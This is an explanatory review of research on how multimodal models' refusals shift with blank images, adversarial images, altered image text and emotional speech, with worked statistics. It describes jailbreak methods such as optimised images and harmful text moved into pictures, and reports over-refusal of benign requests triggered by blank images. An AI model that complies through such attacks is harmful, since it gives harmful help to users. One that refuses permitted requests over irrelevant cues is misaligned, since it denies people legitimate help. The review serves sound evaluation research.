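# How consistently safety-tuned multimodal models respond to adversarial images and audio: what recent studies measured

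## What is measured, and what variance means here

Multimodal models are language models that accept images, audio or video as well as text. Developers give most of them further training so that they decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones; the usual name for the result is a safety-tuned model. Refusal in such a model is a learned tendency, and it can shift while the request stays the same. A model may refuse a typed question and then answer it once a picture comes along with it, or refuse on one attempt and answer on the next. Variance, in the loose sense that suits this subject, means any measured spread of that kind, whether across inputs, runs or models. (Statisticians reserve the word for the square of the standard deviation, which goes by "statistical variance" below.)

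Research on the problem started with images. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used optimised images to make open multimodal models produce toxic text, while the text-based attacks they tried mostly failed against aligned models. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) found in three open models that a single optimised image could make a model comply with a wide range of harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

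These images are adversarial inputs, meaning that somebody designs or chooses them to get an answer that safety training should prevent. The literature on such inputs is now large, but most of it concerns images and video. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates the experiments of 65 works, of which 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. Twenty-one of the 65 target safety training; most of the others test attacks meant to make a model misperceive its input, hijack its instructions or corrupt its training. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest results, but the imbalance is wide enough that conclusions about speech rest on much less evidence than conclusions about images. Showing that an attack can succeed also doesn't establish how consistently a model refuses when the request changes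 little or not at all.

### How an image or a recording reaches the language model

A language model works on numbers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and computes from the sequence of vectors which token is likely to come next. A picture has to take the same form before the model can use it. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, set out the usual arrangement. A vision encoder, typically a network that has already learned from a large stock of images, turns the pixels into vectors that summarise the picture. A projection module converts those vectors into the space of the word embeddings, which makes them "visual tokens". The visual tokens join the tokens of the typed prompt, and the language model generates its answer from the combined sequence. In symbols:

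answer = LLM( projection( encoder( image ) ), text )

Models process recordings the same way they process images, but with an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder. This encoder works from the sound itself, so its vectors can capture not only the words but also the speaker's tone, much of which a written transcript would lose.

Even a blank image takes up space in the model's input sequence. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Uncontrolled Variable* that Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, converts a blank square of 512 by 512 pixels into 256 visual tokens and one of 1536 by 1536 into 2,304. It is harder to say what an image with content becomes. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) ran an image of written words through the encoder and projection of LLaVA, an early open model that cannot reliably read writing in images, and searched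 the model's vocabulary for the tokens closest to the resulting vectors. The closest tokens included "illegal", "method" and "organ", so some of the words' meaning had survived the conversion even though LLaVA could not transcribe them. This closeness does not show whether the language model then used that meaning.

Pixels also give an attacker finer control than words do, because their values can change in tiny steps. Qi and colleagues counted the possible inputs for MiniGPT-4, one of their three models, where an image fills 32 token positions. The number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits, while the number of possible texts of the same length, drawn from a 10,000-word dictionary, has 129 digits.

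A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the first tokens matter most. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful text will continue it without further prompting. D'Incà and colleagues apply their method for strengthening refusal only at the first generated token because, they argue, it largely determines the rest. A small shift in probabilities at the start can therefore decide between a full refusal and a full answer, which is probably part of why slight changes to the input can have all-or-nothing effects.

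### How safety fine-tuning teaches refusal

After pre-training, a language model continues text whether or not it is harmful. Developers then train it further to refuse harmful requests. In instruction tuning, they train it on instructions paired with the answers they want, which for harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Both procedures adjust the model's parameters gradually, without an explicit rule about which requests are harmful. The model therefore has to generalise from its examples, and it may learn to rely on the wrong feature of them.

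Most of those examples are text. D'Incà and colleagues point out that harmful requests involving images are much harder to collect, so multimodal models typically inherit refusal from the language model inside them and get little safety training of their own. Ren and colleagues report that the earlier LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 relied mainly on this inherited refusal, whereas the later Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL had safety training after their developers had joined the visual and textual parts. When Ren and colleagues wrote in 2025, the image-and-text datasets for such training were still limited in coverage and scale.

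More data of the same kind may not be enough. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), which introduces a new dataset, argues that existing datasets mostly pair a better response with a worse one. These pairs teach a model how to respond but give it little guidance on how the picture should affect its judgement. The model can then overlook danger in a picture, or refuse just because the picture looks sensitive.

Adversarial inputs exploit this weakness in different ways. Some contain small changes to pixels or sound that a person would hardly notice. Some put the harmful content in the image or recording, while the typed text looks innocent. Others combine an image and a text that are harmless alone but harmful together.

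Safety data may not cover all of these. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset that pairs each text with several images. The training set contains the cases whose text expresses dangerous intent. The easy test set contains cases with neutral text and visibly harmful images, and the hard test set contains cases with nothing harmful in either the text or the images.

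Much of the variance researchers have measured involves no harmful image or sound. Any harm is in the request, and researchers test whether an innocuous input, such as an angry voice or a blank picture, changes the response.

### Ten requests under two conditions

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Each is misleading without the other, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025) combines both concerns in one score, the refusal rate on jailbreak attempts minus the refusal rate on borderline requests, but the score alone doesn't show which rate changed.

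The table below uses invented data. The model receives five harmful and five harmless requests, each once as text alone and once as the same text with an image.

| Request | Type | Text only | Same text with an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful answer | refusal |
| 2 | harmful | refusal | harmful answer |
| 3 | harmful | harmful answer | refusal |
| 4 | harmful | refusal | harmful answer |
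| 5 | harmful | refusal | refusal |
| 6 | harmless | answer | answer |
| 7 | harmless | answer | refusal |
| 8 | harmless | refusal | refusal |
| 9 | harmless | answer | refusal |
| 10 | harmless | answer | answer |

The ASR is 40% (two in five) in both columns, but four of the five harmful requests flipped, meaning that the response changed from refusal to answer or the reverse although the request stayed the same. The average ASR alone doesn't show these changes. The benign refusal rate did change, rising from 20% to 60%.

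Two numbers commonly describe how much a rate varies between conditions. The range (Δ) is the highest value minus the lowest, which here is 0 points for the ASR and 40 points for benign refusals. The standard deviation (σ) is the typical distance from the average. It is calculated by squaring each condition's distance from the average, adding up the squares, dividing by the number of conditions minus one and taking the square root. The benign refusal rates lie 20 points either side of their average of 40%, so σ is √(400 + 400), or about 28 points. With only two conditions, σ adds nothing to Δ, but with six tones of voice it helps distinguish one unusual tone from variation across all six. Neither measure captures flips that cancel out, because both are calculated from each condition's overall rate.

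Detecting the flips requires a paired design, in which researchers send the same requests under two conditions and compare the responses request by request. The conditions can differ in any way that leaves the request intact. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presented each of 15,401 harmful items twice, once as a question to answer in words and once as an instruction to point to something in the image, and found that models refused the pointing version substantially less often.

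Zhang and colleagues analyse their pairs with the exact McNemar test, which counts only the requests that flipped. If the change of condition had no systematic effect, flips in either direction would be equally likely. Two flips one way and none the other, as with the harmless requests in the table, would then happen by chance half the time. One of their comparisons had a split of 22 to none, which would happen by chance about once in two million times.

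Flips that cancel out also occur in real data. When Zhang and colleagues attached a blank image to 100 harmful requests for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate went from 14% to 13%, with five requests gaining a harmful answer and six losing one. In another of their tests, adding irrelevant text left the refusal rate of Qwen3-VL 8B at exactly 54%, with eight flips in each direction. The change of input may have affected particular requests in opposite ways, or the model may have flipped on about as many requests as it would have if the researchers had sent the same input again. Only repeated runs of each condition can distinguish between these explanations.

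Pairing has a further advantage, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works out for ordinary capability tests. Questions differ in difficulty, and a model's score depends partly on which ones happen to be in the test. If both conditions use the same questions, much of that luck cancels. For scores A and B on the same questions, the statistical variance of the difference is

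Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the last term, the covariance, is large when A and B tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models need to differ by about 11 points before an unpaired comparison counts as statistically significant. A paired comparison needs about 8, and a paired comparison that also averages over repeated answers needs 2 to 4. Those figures are for accuracy and would not carry over exactly to refusals, but many safety studies use 100 requests or so, and the same arithmetic applies to them.

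The request has to stay the same when it moves from text to another channel, which is harder than it sounds. *MMAligner* (2026) had two other models check whether the text-only and image versions of its prompts expressed the same intent, and they agreed in at least 97% of cases. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) used one neutral synthetic voice throughout and tested comprehension before scoring safety. Without such a test, a model that misheard a harmful request and gave an irrelevant answer could be scored as safe.

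Attack success rates also depend on what counts as success. As Ren and colleagues complain, many studies count any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so they include irrelevant answers. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, scored responses to the same spoken requests both by this rule and with a judge (the person or model that labels answers, here GPT-4o). For SALMONN 7B, an open audio model, 87% of responses lacked a refusal phrase, while the judge found harmful content in 28%.

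Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate (ASR) estimates an underlying probability, that the judge is part of the measuring instrument, and that two ASRs are comparable only if they validly estimate comparable quantities. They liken the common mistake to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

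### Input, run and model

Two refusal rates might differ by ten points because the input changed: the wording and the model are the same, but there is now an image, a different tone of voice or a different channel. A paired design is best at isolating this kind of variation.

Results can also vary when the same test is repeated. Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Zhang and colleagues report that the models they tested are not deterministic even at temperature 0, which should remove that randomness. The text-only refusal rate of Qwen3-VL 8B was 51%, 54% and 53% in three separate collections, so they collect both sides of every comparison in a single job. Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem either. Wang calls it brittle because it works only for exactly the same model.

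Averages can also hide this kind of spread. Chouldechova and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to 100 harmful text prompts at different temperatures. The average ASR for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success chances of individual prompts spread out greatly. Those individual chances matter most to an attacker who can try again. ASR@k accounts for repeated attempts by measuring the share of harmful requests that receive at least one harmful answer in k attempts. If attempts are independent, a request with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

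The ten-point difference may also come from testing a different model, or a later release of the same one. Zhang and colleagues count six things that change together between a commercial model and an open one: the model family, the pre-training, the safety training, the vision encoder, the software that runs the model and any filtering by the vendor. Giving two models the same prompts can show that they behave differently, but not which of the six is responsible.

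The judge also adds variance, because a second judge, or the same one on a second pass, may label the same answer differently. If a study changes its judge between two models or two releases, part of a ten-point difference between them may come from that change.

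## A blank image that changes refusals

The simplest change of input is to attach a blank picture. Zhang and colleagues sent the same text with and without a blank white picture, which they call a canvas. All 100 requests in a condition came with a byte-identical file, so the picture contained no information specific to any one request. They set the temperature to 0 and added no guardrail (a separate model or filter that checks inputs or outputs). The companies behind the hosted models, which are reachable only through an online service, may run filters of their own.

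The three test sets each contain 100 harmless requests. The neutral set contains ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction-following. The borderline set comes from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound toxic but are harmless. The third set, from JailbreakBench, contains harmless questions on the same topics as that benchmark's harmful requests. GPT-5 mini judged the responses, and empty ones counted as refusals. The table gives the benign refusal rate in per cent, first for text alone and then with the canvas.

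| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Harmless questions on harmful topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |

With the blank canvas, three of the four models refused borderline requests, such as harmless questions about privacy or self-harm, more often by 23 to 51 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant change. Refusal rates for neutral requests hardly changed, except on Flash-Lite, so the effect was mostly limited to borderline requests.

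Zhang and colleagues found a sampling problem in their borderline result. OR-Bench orders its requests by category, and the first 100, which they had used, cover only deception and harassment. They therefore repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 requests, 30 from each of the benchmark's ten categories. The increases in refusals were slightly larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, at 52 and 36 percentage points, while Flash-Lite's grew from 23 points to 35. Refusals rose in every category for all three models, but the categories with the largest increases differed. Claude's refusals of harmless requests about deception rose from 7% to 87%, while Flash-Lite's largest increase was on sexual topics.

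### A black canvas against a white one

Flash-Lite's refusals depended on the color of a blank image, not just on whether an image was present. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 100 borderline requests, using a white square and a black square of the same size. The model refused 22 requests with the black square that it answered with the white one, and no requests changed in the other direction.

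The exact McNemar test treats each flip as a fair coin toss. The chance that all 22 go towards refusal is 0.5²², and the chance that all 22 go towards answering is the same, so

p = 2 × 0.5²² ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁷

When some flips go the other way, the test adds up the chances of every split at least as lopsided as the observed one. For n flips, of which m went in the rarer direction,

p = 2 × 0.5ⁿ × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)]

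where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i flips out of n. (When the split is even, p is simply 1.) On Qwen3-VL 8B, for example, the largest blank square led to more refusals than the smallest, with 18 flips to 2. The bracket is then 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, and p is 2 × 211 / 2²⁰, or about 0.0004.

The test also largely addresses the concern that answers vary randomly between runs. Random variation would flip some answers whatever the researchers changed, but those flips should go in both directions. All 22 flips went in the same direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

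Zhang and colleagues ran 69 tests, so a few would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. They corrected for this within groups of related tests, though they acknowledge choosing the groups after seeing the data. That choice makes little difference to the main results, because the borderline increases on the three hosted models and the black-versus-white result remain significant even if the threshold is divided by 69.

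### Size, content and the other controls

Colour mattered much less on Qwen3-VL, where white, grey and black squares of the same size gave results within 3 to 7 points of one another. Size mattered more. For all three colours, the increase over text alone grew with each step up in size, from 20–23 points for a square 256 pixels wide to 35–39 points for one 1,536 pixels wide.

To test content, the researchers used a line drawing of a rabbit and a picture of a typed sentence about a mountain landscape, both unrelated to the requests. Compared with a blank image of the same size, the typed sentence raised the refusal rate by a further 30 points on Flash-Lite and 28 on Claude. It added only 1 point on GPT-4o mini, whose refusal rate stayed within an 8-point range across every size, colour and kind of content. Three different drawings and three different sentences gave similar results on each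 model, so the extra refusals do not depend on one particular image. The colour result can't be checked this way, because plain black squares of the same size are all the same image.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by telling the model, in a system message, that the image was a placeholder carrying no information and asking the model to disregard it. A system message is text the model receives from the developer along with the user's request. The increase fell from 54 to 42 points on Claude, from 30 to 23 on GPT-4o mini and from 23 to 17 on Flash-Lite, so roughly three-quarters of the effect remained.

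The instruction backfired on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 15% of requests with the canvas alone, but adding the instruction raised this to 47%. The researchers then removed the image and built up the system message piece by piece. The model refused 14% of requests without a system message. An instruction to respond to the text of the request raised this to 24%, and adding a sentence saying that any attached file was a placeholder raised it to 40%. Replacing "file" with "image" made no difference. Mentioning an attachment seems to make this model refuse more often, whether or not there is one.

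So the other models may also be responding to something in the wording around an image. Zhang and colleagues checked this only on Qwen3-VL. In both conditions, they used the same system message, which mentioned an image in terms that were true whether or not one was attached. The blank image still raised refusals from 59% to 79%, with 20 responses changing to refusals and none changing the other way.

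The number of tokens a large canvas takes up can't by itself explain the effect on Qwen3-VL. Irrelevant text of the same length as the largest canvas left the model's refusal rate at 54%, while the rate with that canvas was 86%. The two conditions differed on 34 requests, and in 33 of those the model refused with the canvas and answered with the text.

The software that runs a model could also be responsible. The researchers tested this with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, by running it both through Amazon's Bedrock service and themselves. Refusal rates in the two setups differed by 1 point, both with text alone and with a blank canvas, and the canvas added 7 points in each setup. This is a weak test of the larger effects, because 7 points is a small effect and the uncertainty in the comparison is nearly as large. The researchers would have preferred to use Qwen3-VL, but Bedrock offered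 only a version too big for them to run.

### Models that do not react, and models that react the other way

Zhang and colleagues could rule out hidden company filters by running open models themselves. The five they tested on the borderline requests gave mixed results. Qwen3-VL 8B went from 51% to 83%, an effect as large as those on the hosted models. InternVL3 8B rose by 7 points, which is within chance, and Gemma's 9-point change was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Pixtral 12B, from the French company Mistral, showed no effect. Much of the later work, including the controls for wording and length, used Qwen3-VL because it had shown the largest effect. Picking a model that way tends to exaggerate the effect, but two further collections gave 28 and 29 points, so most of the original 32 was real.

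On harmful requests, however, the blank image raised Pixtral's attack success rate (ASR) from 48% to 81%. Thirty-seven requests got a harmful answer only with the image attached, and four only without it. The same image made Claude refuse harmless questions.

A blank image affects LLaVA as well as Pixtral. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report that it raised the ASR of LLaVA 1.5 7B by 28 points on HADES, a set of harmful requests with accompanying images. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA because of that report. On their own requests, the blank image raised its ASR from 37% to 76%, with 39 responses changing from safe to harmful and none changing the other way.

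Researchers disagree about what happens inside the models that refuse less often. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of LLaVA 1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. They averaged the activations for safe and unsafe text requests separately, and used the difference between the two averages to define a direction from unsafe to safe. Adding an image to a harmful request moved its activations in the safe direction, even when the image was blank, so they attribute the shift to the visual input itself rather than to what the picture shows. On this account, the model misclassifies the harmful request as harmless.

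Wei and colleagues disagree, concluding that the model still detects the harm but no longer refuses. In LLaVA's activations, harmful requests that the model answered remained clearly distinct from harmless ones, and the harmful answers often included warnings. Shifting the activations of refused requests towards those of answered ones turned 68% to 80% of the refusals into harmful answers, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, both studies looked at models that become less strict, and neither explains why Claude or Qwen3-VL becomes stricter.

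### What the extra refusals buy

A stricter model should also refuse more harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the harmful part of OR-Bench, built in the same way as the borderline part. The canvas reduced the attack success rate from 18% to 0% on Claude, from 11% to 5% on Flash-Lite and from 6% to 1% on GPT-4o mini, although the drop on GPT-4o mini could be chance. The canvas improved refusal of harmful requests on at least one model, but it came with many more refusals of harmless ones.

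Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are and how much worse a harmful answer is than a false refusal. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, and let one harmful answer be as bad as k false refusals. Out of N requests, the canvas prevents N × π × Δharmful harmful answers and causes N × (1 − π) × Δbenign false refusals, where Δharmful is the drop in ASR and Δbenign the rise in benign refusals. The two sides balance at

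k* = ((1 − π) / π) × (Δbenign / Δharmful)

If 1% of Claude's traffic is harmful, 10,000 requests would include 100 harmful ones, of which the canvas stops 18, and 9,900 harmless ones, of which it blocks about 5,050. The canvas is therefore worth using only if a harmful answer is at least about 280 times as bad as a false refusal (99 × 51/18).

| Model | Added false refusals (points) | Prevented harmful answers (points) | k* at 1% harmful traffic |
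|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 18 | 280 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23 | 6 | 380 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 5 | 670 |

These figures make the canvas look worse than it would be in ordinary use. The formula applies the increase in refusals of borderline requests to all harmless requests, but Claude did not refuse neutral requests more often. If one harmless request in ten were borderline and the rest neutral, Claude's k* would fall to about 28. The assumed share of harmful traffic matters just as much. The original 280 becomes 26 if 10% of traffic is harmful, and 2,800 if 0.1% is. Some people would accept a ratio of 28 for serious harms, and Zhang and colleagues decline to say whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

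Adding a blank image is harder to justify for Qwen3-VL. Without an image, the model gave harmful answers to only 2% of harmful requests, so the blank image could prevent very few, yet it raised refusals of benign requests by 29 percentage points.

The researchers then gave Qwen3-VL harmful requests that succeeded more often. When these were plainly worded, the canvas lowered the ASR from 17% to 7%. In the ten requests that changed, the model had first refused but then supplied the harmful material, whereas with the canvas it kept refusing. When the same requests were disguised as computer code, the ASR rose from 63% to 73% with the canvas, a difference just short of significance. The benefit may therefore depend on how the request is written, even on a single model.

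### Could an attached image be a reasonable warning sign?

This may be partly because people attach images more often when they ask about something sensitive or try to get around a model's safety training. A model that learned this pattern in training would be right to be more careful with requests that include images. In the formula, π would be higher for requests with images than for the rest, and k* would be lower.

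Zhang and colleagues take this explanation seriously but acknowledge that they can't measure how images and risk are correlated in real traffic, so they argue against it indirectly. If a model treats an attachment as a warning sign, its refusals should depend on whether there is an image, not on which uninformative image it is. Yet refusals changed with colour on one model, with size on another and with irrelevant content on two. The effect mostly persisted when models were told to disregard the image, and it reversed on Pixtral and LLaVA. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a sentence about an attachment was enough to produce a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues call the behaviour a shortcut.

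Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Typed text in a picture is a known way to deliver an attack, so a model could have some reason to be wary of any image with writing in it, even a sentence about mountains. It might also have good reason to be suspicious of a message insisting that an attachment should be ignored. The reversal on Pixtral shows that models differ, but it is little help in judging whether Claude's caution is justified.

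The colour and size results are harder to justify, since there is no obvious reason to treat a black square as riskier than a white one, or a large blank square as riskier than a small one. But they show only that the caution is badly calibrated. A model could learn a real association between images and risk and still apply it erratically to blank squares, which it has probably seldom seen in training. "Shortcut" therefore describes the behaviour well enough, but its origin remains open. Records of real use showing how often requests with and without images are harmful would help more than further tests on blank images.

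The test also differs from ordinary use because none of the images was a photograph, which a person asking about a rash or a suspicious letter would probably attach. The results with drawings and typed text suggest that photographs could affect some models at least as strongly, but these data don't show whether they do. A relevant photograph might also reduce refusals by making a harmless purpose clearer.

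### The control that an image attack needs

Attaching a blank image, which was not designed to get around safety training, mostly made the hosted models refuse more often. This matters for research on image attacks because every such attack also attaches an image. If researchers compare an attack with text alone, they measure the combined effect of the image's content and of attaching any image at all.

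Suppose an adversarial image raises Pixtral's ASR from 48% to 85%. Only about 4 of those 37 points would come from the image's design, because a blank canvas already raises the ASR to 81%. Ignoring the blank-canvas result can also hide an image's effect when the canvas makes a model stricter. If the same adversarial image lowered Claude's ASR from 18% to 10%, it would appear to have failed, but its content would have added 10 points, because the ASR with a blank canvas was 0%.

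Many studies also reword the request. They replace the harmful phrase with something vague, such as "this product", and show the product in the picture. Zou and colleagues cite a result in which moving the harmful content into images raised the ASR of LLaVA 1.5 13B by about 28 points on MM-SafetyBench, another set of harmful requests. Wei and colleagues found that a blank image raised the smaller LLaVA's ASR by about as much. The models and requests differ, so the figures can't be subtracted, but a rise of that size does not by itself show that the picture's content was responsible. Wei and colleagues point out that the new wording could itself cause some of the rise.

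Their own experiments isolate the effect of an image's content. In the first, they kept each explicitly harmful request unchanged and paired it with related pictures under varying amounts of visual noise, from pure noise to a clear picture. The ASR on LLaVA 1.5 7B rose as the harmful content became more visible. In the second, they ranked five pictures for each request by how closely they matched the text, and the closer matches had higher ASRs. Both tests included an image in every condition and kept the text the same, so the differences come from what the pictures show. On LLaVA, then, the presence of an image and its content both matter.

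No single image works as a neutral control. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a white square and a black one gave very different baselines on Flash-Lite, and on Qwen3-VL the baseline depended on the image's size. The control image should therefore match the attack image in dimensions, and it would be safer to use several controls, including some with harmless drawings or text.

### Slight changes to an image that does have content

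*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) used pictures of written instructions, rather than blank images, to test whether a model behaves consistently when only an image's appearance changes. The typed request was always "Describe the image", which is harmless, while the text in the picture might ask how to make a bomb.

The benchmark covers 12 categories of harm, with 100 harmful instructions in each. Every instruction has a harmless counterpart with the same sentence structure, in which a word such as "bomb" becomes "cake". The images for the two versions have nearly the same layout and differ only in the words, which avoids the problem with image attacks described above. The researchers also made five variants of every image: with a photograph or visual noise as background, rotated, in smaller type, and translated into Chinese. Including the originals, they tested 18 models on 14,400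 images.

Three other models judged the responses. A direct answer describes the picture without a warning, and a safe completion describes it but warns about the harmful text. Ren, Nakov and Naseem consider the safe completion ideal, because the user asked only for a description. They subtract the direct answer rate on harmful pictures from the rate on harmless ones to find how much the harmful words alone change a model's behaviour.

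Nearly every model described the harmless pictures almost every time, but refusal rates on the harmful ones varied widely. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the time and Llama 4 Scout about 70%, while GPT-5 and Pixtral refused 3%. Safe completions were rare for every model. GPT-5 Nano had the most, at 12.9%. The benchmark counts safe completions as refusals, so they make up most of that model's reported 14.5% refusal rate.

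The slight changes had the largest effects on the models that refused most. The refusal rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini varied by more than 25 points across the variants, and a noisy background alone raised GPT-4.1's rate from 70% to 82%. The rates of the Gemini and GPT-5 families varied by less than 5 points on average. Ren, Nakov and Naseem infer that models that refuse heavily also tend to have fragile safety behaviour. Part of that pattern may be arithmetic, since a refusal rate of 3% can fall by only 3 points, while a rate of 70% can move a long way in either direction.

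Some large changes also don't show up in the averages. GPT-5 Nano is from one of the stable families, but its rate of direct answers fell from 86% to 62% when the text was in Chinese. Qwen2.5-VL 32B's rate fell from 80% to 61%. But translation changes the input much more than rotation does, and a model that reads Chinese less well might respond differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

Some of the variation on harmful pictures may also come from trouble reading the smaller type. The researchers chose variants they expected to stay readable, but in their preliminary tests, shrinking the type cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on harmless pictures from 92% to 72%. The benchmark compares overall rates and does not count flips, so it misses changes that cancel out.

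## The same harmful request spoken with different emotions

Unlike a blank image, a recording always adds information to a request, because speech always carries a tone of voice. In October 2025, Feng and colleagues tested whether tone affects safety by giving ten audio models the same harmful requests in neutral, angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices. Models should never give harmful answers to these requests, whatever the tone, so differences between tones can't be justified as sensible caution.

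### Sixteen recordings of each request

The researchers used a speech synthesis program to read aloud 520 short written requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of requests for harmful material. The program produced each emotion by imitating a sample from CREMA-D, a collection of emotional recordings, while the speaker's characteristics stayed fixed. They recorded each request once in a neutral voice and three times in each of five other emotions, at low, medium and high intensity, for a total of 16 recordings per request and 8,320 overall.

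At least three people checked every recording, after passing a trial in which they labelled known samples with at least 95% accuracy. They confirmed that the speech sounded natural and matched the text, and labelled its emotion and intensity. If they disagreed about an emotional recording, the researchers synthesised it again. The emotions are therefore clear to human listeners, probably clearer than in much ordinary speech.

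All ten models used greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token), so differences between emotions should come mainly from the recordings.

The recordings also differed in length. The disgusted ones averaged 8.4 seconds, compared with 7.0 to 7.4 seconds for the others. Disgust produced the highest or joint-highest rate of harmful answers on three models, including both of Google's, and slower speech might explain part of that.

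### Refusal phrases and harmful content

Feng and colleagues use two scores. The non-refusal rate is the share of responses that contain no stock refusal phrase. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that GPT-4o judged both to follow the request and to provide harmful information.

An emotion can rank high on one measure and low on the other. With SALMONN 7B, angry speech had the highest non-refusal rate (91%) but nearly the lowest unsafe rate (22%), while neutral speech had the lowest non-refusal rate (83%) and the highest unsafe rate (34%). Perhaps the model understood angry speech less well and gave more answers that neither refused nor helped, but the study did not test comprehension.

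The refusal-phrase rule also counts some harmful responses as refusals. When SALMONN 13B received the requests as text, 30% of its responses lacked a refusal phrase, but GPT-4o labeled 48% as containing harmful content. So at least 18% of the responses must have contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content. The unsafe rate is the better measure of harm, although the study reports no comparison between GPT-4o's labels and human ones.

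### Working out the spread

Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, had these non-refusal rates, in per cent:

| Neutral | Angry | Disgusted | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.92 | 2.95 | 4.87 | 5.51 | 4.94 | 4.68 |

The average is 4.98. The range Δ is 6.92 − 2.95 = 3.97 points. For the standard deviation σ, the squared distances from the average add up to about 8.27, so

σ = √(8.27 / 5) ≈ 1.29

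Most of this comes from the neutral and angry rates, which contribute 7.9 of the 8.27. The other four rates are within about half a point of the average.

MiniCPM-o 2.6, another open model, had the widest range in non-refusal rate across emotions, at 19.10 points. The rate was 4.6% for sad speech, 5.2% for neutral speech and 23.7% for angry speech. Much of the increase from neutral to angry speech came from responses that were not harmful, but the unsafe rate still more than doubled, from 3.3% to 8.0%.

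For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the non-refusal rate ranged from 7.8% for sad speech to 13.0% for disgusted speech, and the unsafe rate from 2.8% to 4.8%.

Qwen2.5-Omni's unsafe rate for speech hardly changed across the six emotions, staying between 0.13% and 0.38%. Its rate for text was higher, at 0.96%.

### How much of a range could be chance

A different set of 520 requests, or a second recording of the same ones, would give slightly different rates. If n independent recordings give a rate p, the standard error (the typical size of such a difference) is

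√( p(1 − p) / n )

Each non-neutral emotion has 1,560 recordings, so a rate of 3% would have a standard error of 0.43 points. But a model that answers a request at low intensity will often answer it at medium and high intensity too, so the three recordings are not independent. If r is the correlation between their results, the 1,560 recordings are worth only

1,560 / (1 + 2r)

independent ones. With r at 1, that leaves 520, and the standard error rises to 0.75 points. The true figure lies somewhere between the two.

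The range is the difference between the highest and lowest of six rates, so it needs a stricter test than a single rate. Even if emotion had no effect, the range of six independent rates would exceed about four standard errors one time in 20. For rates around 3%, that threshold is between 1.7 and 3.0 points. The table applies the same calculation to each model's unsafe rate.

| Model | Average unsafe rate (%) | Δ (points) | Limit for chance (points) | Δ ÷ average |
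|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.5–0.9 | 1.04 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.8–1.4 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.84 | 1.61 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.61 | 1.41 | 1.6–2.8 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.39 | 2.05 | 1.8–3.2 | 0.60 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 4.88 | 4.87 | 2.2–3.8 | 1.00 |
| SpeechGPT | 15.06 | 4.68 | 3.6–6.3 | 0.31 |
| SALMONN 7B | 28.12 | 12.50 | 4.6–7.9 | 0.44 |
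| Typhoon-audio | 68.21 | 7.75 | 4.8–8.2 | 0.11 |
| SALMONN 13B | 73.55 | 10.26 | 4.5–7.8 | 0.14 |

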